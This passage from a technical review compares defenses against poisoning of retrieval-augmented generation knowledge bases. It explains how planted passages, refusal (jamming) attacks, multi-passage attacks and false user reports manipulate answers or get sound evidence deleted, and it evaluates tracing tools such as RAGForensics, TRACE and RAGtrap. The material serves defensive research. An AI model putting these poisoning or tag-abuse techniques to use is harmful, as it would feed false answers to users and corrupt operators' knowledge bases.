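Cui and Liu's main measure, character F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and falls if a method highlights too much text or too little. RAGForensics scored between 0.03 and 0.14 on Natural Questions and between 0.10 and 0.34 on MS-MARCO, and RAGOrigin's scores were almost identical. Methods that flag whole passages inevitably score low on this measure, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the right passages were flagged. They matter to an operator with long passages, because deleting a passage to remove a planted sentence also deletes the genuine text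 around it. Cui and Liu also built a version of RAGForensics in which the judge model quotes the words that support the wrong answer. It scored 0.36 to 0.72 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.85 to 0.98 for their own method, RAGCharacter.

The same experiments suggest that RAGForensics could miss poisoned passages when the answering model is newer. When GPT-5-mini received poisoned passages, it declined to answer 88% to 97% of the time and gave a planted answer in at most about 10% of cases, so users would mostly report a missing answer. A passage that names Tim Cook as CEO of OpenAI doesn't support the answer "I don't know". A judge model asked whether it does could correctly answer "no" and leave the passage in the knowledge base, even if its conflict with other passages made the system decline.

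Zhang, Liu and colleagues exclude untargeted attacks, in which the attacker will accept any wrong answer. In these attacks, the reported answer gives the judge model too little information to identify the poisoned passages.

RAGForensics may also miss attacks that depend on several passages. *Who Taught the Lie?* tests an attack that works only when two planted passages appear together. RAGOrigin classified 96% to 100% of passages correctly in that test, but the paper gives no result for RAGForensics. Dahal and Xiong designed a version with only one planted passage, where the model produces the target answer by combining that passage with benign ones already in the knowledge base. They confirm a case by removing each part in turn and checking that the target answer disappears. RAGForensics could miss this attack because its judge model would see the planted passage without the benign text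 that completes the false answer.

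## Tracing after an attack compared with preventing it

Most defenses against RAG poisoning try to keep planted passages from changing the answer. Some filter what the retriever returns, others change how the model uses it, and a few check the response before the user gets it. RAGForensics is useful only when an attack gets past these defenses, so its value depends partly on how often they fail.

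### How the main defenses work and where they fail

A perplexity filter drops any passage whose perplexity is above a cut-off. For a passage u made up of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(u) = exp(−(1/n) · Σⱼ log P(uⱼ | u₁, …, uⱼ₋₁))

PoisonedRAG's fluent false claims often get past such a filter, as they did in the tracing tests. The cut-off is also hard to choose. Fang and colleagues point out that a knowledge base mixes sources with different styles, so no single value reliably separates poisoned from benign text.

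Another option is to raise K. Five planted passages fill a context of five but take up only a tenth of a context of 50. This helps only if the other passages contain the right answer. For most Natural Questions queries, Fang and colleagues found just one passage supporting the correct answer in the top five, and retrieving more mostly added irrelevant text. When they added five extra correct passages per question to the knowledge base, the ASR of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11%, and with 30 extra passages it fell to 3%. An operator can't easily copy this, because the researchers knew which questions were under attack and started each added passage with the question. CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed to make each planted passage as effective as possible, still succeeded on 50% of the questions with five extra passages and 20% with 30.

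RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each passage separately. It then collects keywords from these answers, discards the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest. If two passages name Tim Cook as CEO of OpenAI and three name Sam Altman, the final answer should be Altman. Zhang, Xin and colleagues note that the method fails when attackers have poisoned more than half of the retrieved passages. Fewer poisoned passages may be enough, since a benign passage that doesn't mention the CEO adds no support for Altman. RobustRAG also has to call the model at least K times for every question, even when there is no attack.

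*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the answering model's activations to detect poisoned responses. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. RevPRAG records them at the last token of the prompt and passes them to a second neural network, trained on labeled examples to place correct responses close together and far from poisoned ones. A new response gets the label of its nearest labeled example. On Natural Questions, RevPRAG caught 98% to 99% of the poisoned responses from five models and wrongly flagged at most 1.9% of the correct ones.

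RevPRAG needs access to the model's activations to reach that accuracy, which rules out most commercial models. The operator must also produce poisoned examples for training, and may need new ones for a new kind of attack. RevPRAG flags a response without identifying the passage behind it, so the poisoned passage stays in the knowledge base. But it could pass the question and the suspect answer to RAGForensics before any user sees the answer.

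### How they did in a benchmark

Fang and colleagues tested seven defenses in 2025, using GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and K = 5. The table gives the results for five of them on Natural Questions. The two middle columns cover seven attacks that plant a specific answer, and the last column covers three versions of Jamming, a refusal attack.

| Defense | ASR, specific answers | Correct answers | ASR, Jamming |
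|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51–97% | 1–33% | 59–87% |
| Perplexity filter | 50–98% | 0–34% | 63–88% |
| AstuteRAG | 33–69% | 23–48% | 0–8% |
| InstructRAG | 36–62% | 37–57% | 0–7% |
| RobustRAG | 23–31% | 39–46% | 11–53% |
| TrustRAG | 3–6% | 68–72% | 0–1% |

The perplexity filter made almost no difference. InstructRAG tells the model to fall back on what it learned in training if the passages seem unhelpful or harmful, while AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows and merge this with the passages. Both nearly eliminated the Jamming attacks, which RAGForensics mostly misses, but did much less against planted answers. An operator could reasonably use one of them alongside RAGForensics.

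TrustRAG did best. It clusters the retrieved passages, removes the suspicious ones and has the model answer from the remaining passages and its own knowledge. But it makes answers less accurate when there is no attack. Without an attack, the undefended system answered 82% of the specific-answer questions correctly, and across the benchmark TrustRAG's accuracy was usually more than 20% lower than the undefended system's. According to its logs, TrustRAG often removed every retrieved passage, even when all were benign. The model then has to answer from its training alone, which defeats the purpose of RAG for questions about recent events or internal documents.

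### The case for tracing first

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that operators gain more from tracing poisoned passages than from building more advanced defenses. Following Shan and colleagues, they reason that new attacks keep breaking defenses. Blocking a bad answer also leaves in place both the planted passage and the weakness that let it in.

Another advantage of tracing is that a successful attack reveals the answer the attacker wanted. A filter has to screen passages before that answer is known, but an operator tracing the attack can look for text that supports it.

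Chen and colleagues criticize RAGForensics because tracing cannot start until somebody has received a wrong answer and doubted it. A defense that blocks the attack protects even the first person who asks. If each person who gets the wrong answer reports it with probability r, then on average 1/r people get it before tracing can begin. With one report for every 20 wrong answers, that is 20 people.

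The refusal attacks show that attackers can adapt to tracing too. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues take the milder position that tracing complements defenses. This position is easier to support, because preventing an attack and cleaning up after one are different tasks.

### What removing the traced passages achieved

Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared several defenses with deleting the passages RAGForensics flagged. They used the same three attacks and three question sets as their main tests, with 50 questions for each combination. The table gives the range of ASR across the three attacks and the range of correct answers across all nine combinations.

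| Measure | ASR, Natural Questions | ASR, HotpotQA | ASR, MS-MARCO | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, lower cut-off | 98–100% | 4–64% | 0–62% | 0–82% |
| Retrieving 50 passages | 72% | 82–84% | 52–66% | 10–46% |
| RobustRAG | 28–50% | 54–82% | 14–38% | 14–82% |
| Removing traced passages | 0% | 6–12% | 0% | 40–84% |
| Removal plus benign text enhancement | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96–100% |

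Removing the passages RAGForensics identified left an attack success rate of 0% to 12%, compared with 14% to 82% for RobustRAG and 52% to 84% for retrieving 50 passages. On HotpotQA, each attack still succeeded on three to six questions. RAGForensics missed three to eight poisoned passages per attack on that dataset, so a single missed passage may sometimes be enough to keep an attack working.

The perplexity filter matched or beat removal in four of the nine combinations. In the tracing tests for those four, however, the same cut-off flagged 72% to 80% of the benign passages, although it was meant to flag about a tenth of randomly chosen passages. A filter that discards so many benign passages would harm answers to other questions.

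The comparison favors removal in two ways. First, RAGForensics started with each test question and its wrong answer, while the other defenses had no information that anything had gone wrong. Second, deleting passages for a reported question and then asking it again is closer to checking whether a known error was fixed than to testing whether a defense prevents errors.

The choice of questions also largely explains why RobustRAG looks worse in the RAGForensics paper than in the benchmark by Fang and colleagues. Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept only questions on which the undefended system had given the attacker's answer, so the ASR without a defense is 100% by construction. Fang and colleagues also counted questions on which the attack failed. In their benchmark, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions queries without a defense and on 31% with RobustRAG. If RobustRAG never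 caused an attack to succeed that would otherwise have failed, it failed on half of the questions where it was needed, which matches the 50% that Zhang, Liu and colleagues report for this attack. The white-box attack succeeded on 64% of queries without a defense and on 28% with RobustRAG, so the same calculation gives 44%, which also matches their figure.

Stopping the attacker's answer is also easier than getting the right one. After removal, the system answered only 40% to 84% of the questions correctly. For instruction injection on Natural Questions, RobustRAG produced more correct answers than removal did (66% against 52%), even though the attack still succeeded on 28% of questions. Some of the questions missed after removal probably have little to do with tracing, because attacks are more likely to succeed where the knowledge base has little good evidence, and deleting false passages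 doesn't add any. When the evidence is missing, the model is instructed to say that it doesn't know.

### Supplying the correct answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose to fill this gap with "benign text enhancement", which works as follows:

1. The operator finds the correct answer to the reported question, by asking a person or a more advanced model.
2. A language model writes a passage of at most 30 words that states this answer.
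3. The operator wraps the passage in tags that mark it as the latest information, and changes the RAG system's instructions so that the answering model gives tagged passages priority.
4. The operator stores the question itself in the knowledge base as a stand-in. When the retriever returns it, the system swaps in the tagged passage.

This method resembles PoisonedRAG, except that it promotes a true answer. Both use a copy of the question to get a passage retrieved and a short, machine-written claim to determine the answer. Combined with removing the poisoned passages, this method raised the share of correct answers to between 96% and 100%.

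That result mostly shows that the system will repeat an answer the operator has given it. The method also works one question at a time, and the stored answer can go out of date while still tagged as the latest. The tags create a new risk, because an attacker who learned them could put them in a poisoned passage, and the model is instructed to ignore all other retrieved passages if only one has the tags. The operator would need to strip the tags from incoming text or change them regularly, which is easy because the method needs no retraining.

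### Screening passages before the answer

TRACE, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, checks the retrieved passages before the model answers and needs no report. It looks for several passages that push the model towards the same words. For each token in a passage, with embedding xᵢ, it measures

Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖₂

where y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The gradient shows how strongly a small change in the token's embedding would affect the probability of that phrase. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins any that are adjacent. It keeps phrases that recur in several passages, then repeats the measurement with each of these phrases in place of y. If influential tokens still recur, it raises an alert.

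In the example about OpenAI, "Tim Cook" should recur across the planted passages. The words that TRACE found overlapped with the target answer in about 90% of cases on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and in more than 70% on HotpotQA. An operator could pass such an answer to RAGForensics without waiting for a user to complain.

In Chen and colleagues' tests with three small open models, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of PoisonedRAG attacks, against 85% to 99% for RAGForensics. TRACE took about one second per question with two of the models and nine with the third. RAGForensics took about eight seconds longer than TRACE with two of the models and five seconds longer with the other. The comparison leaves out false alarms, which are a serious problem for TRACE. At a stricter setting than the one compared, TRACE caught 88% of attacks but also raised alerts on 13% of clean questions, and the looser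 setting would raise at least as many.

If one question in 1,000 were under attack, the stricter setting would produce about 150 false alerts for every real one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend TRACE for initial screening, with further checks before anyone acts on an alert. They also say it isn't designed to catch a single planted passage, because nothing would recur. TRACE needs gradients, so an operator can't run it on a model available only through a company's interface.

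TRACE can also raise a false alert when benign passages agree. Chen and colleagues collected 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, and TRACE raised false alerts in 39% of those tests. This limitation is awkward because having several correct passages protected the system in the benchmark by Fang and colleagues.

### What clean-up still needs

RAGCharacter, which Cui and Liu introduced in May 2026, could let an operator delete a planted sentence and keep the rest of the passage. It first hides the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it and queries the model again. If the error persists, it hides whole passages one at a time, then sentences and shorter phrases within the most influential passage, and finally narrows the phrase down by repeatedly halving it. In Cui and Liu's example, a system gives Sydney as the capital of Australia,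 and the search ends inside the sentence "Australia's capital is Sydney".

On Natural Questions, 93% to 98% of the text in passages RAGForensics flagged lay outside the planted words, depending on the attack. For RAGCharacter, the figure was 0.3% to 13%. On MS-MARCO, the ranges were 76% to 95% for RAGForensics and 0% to 23% for RAGCharacter. Cui and Liu acknowledge that starting from the words of the wrong answer may favor attacks that state the answer openly. They also didn't test rerunning the retriever after editing a passage, although the edit could change the passage's rank.

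The operator also needs to know where a poisoned passage came from. *RAGtrap* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) proposes creating a signed record when each passage enters the knowledge base. The record stores the passage's source and the passage's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. One index maps each hash to its source, and another maps each source to everything it supplied. Once RAGForensics has flagged a passage, the operator can look up its source and delete the other passages from that source. In the earlier worked example, this would remove p5, which the search loop never reached, if p5 came from the same source as the other poisoned passages.

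Kapelinski and Kreutz tested this on 206 documents with three planted passages in each. Deleting every affected document removed 1,290 passages, 672 of them benign. Deleting by source removed the 618 planted passages and nothing else, because they all belonged to one invented source that supplied nothing benign. Wikipedia supplies both good and bad text, so an operator would have to record individual editors for the method to be as precise.

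A RAGtrap lookup took 79 millionths of a second, while RAGForensics took 1.7 seconds on the same machine to judge whether a passage was poisoned, which RAGtrap cannot do. RAGtrap also needs an exact copy of the stored text, so when Kapelinski and Kreutz altered about half of the suspect passages, the share it could trace fell from 99% to 50%. An operator can avoid this problem by logging which stored passages the system used for each answer.

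In a test with a small, three-billion-parameter judge model, RAGForensics caught 96% of the poisoned passages but wrongly flagged 13% of the benign ones, so someone should check the flagged passages before deleting them.

False reports are a bigger danger, and Cui and Liu exclude them from their study. Suppose someone falsely reports "Sam Altman" as a wrong answer to the question about OpenAI. The judge model would probably flag every passage that names Altman, and the search would continue until it found K passages that don't name him. The person could get the best evidence deleted this way without adding anything to the knowledge base. A single planted passage naming Tim Cook would then have few passages contradicting it.

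Asking the question again after the deletion would not expose the trick, because the answer would probably change and the clean-up would look successful. Asking the model without any passages would help here, because it probably learned who runs OpenAI in training and would repeat the reported answer. This check would not help with a company's internal documents, which the model was not trained on.

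A reviewer therefore has to check whether the reported answer is wrong before anyone deletes anything. Each report usually involves only a handful of passages, and benign text enhancement already requires someone to find the correct answer. The operator could hide the flagged passages from retrieval in the meantime, but if the report is false, hiding them gives the attacker what they wanted until the review ends. Review matters even more before deleting by source, because one false report could remove everything a reliable source has supplied.
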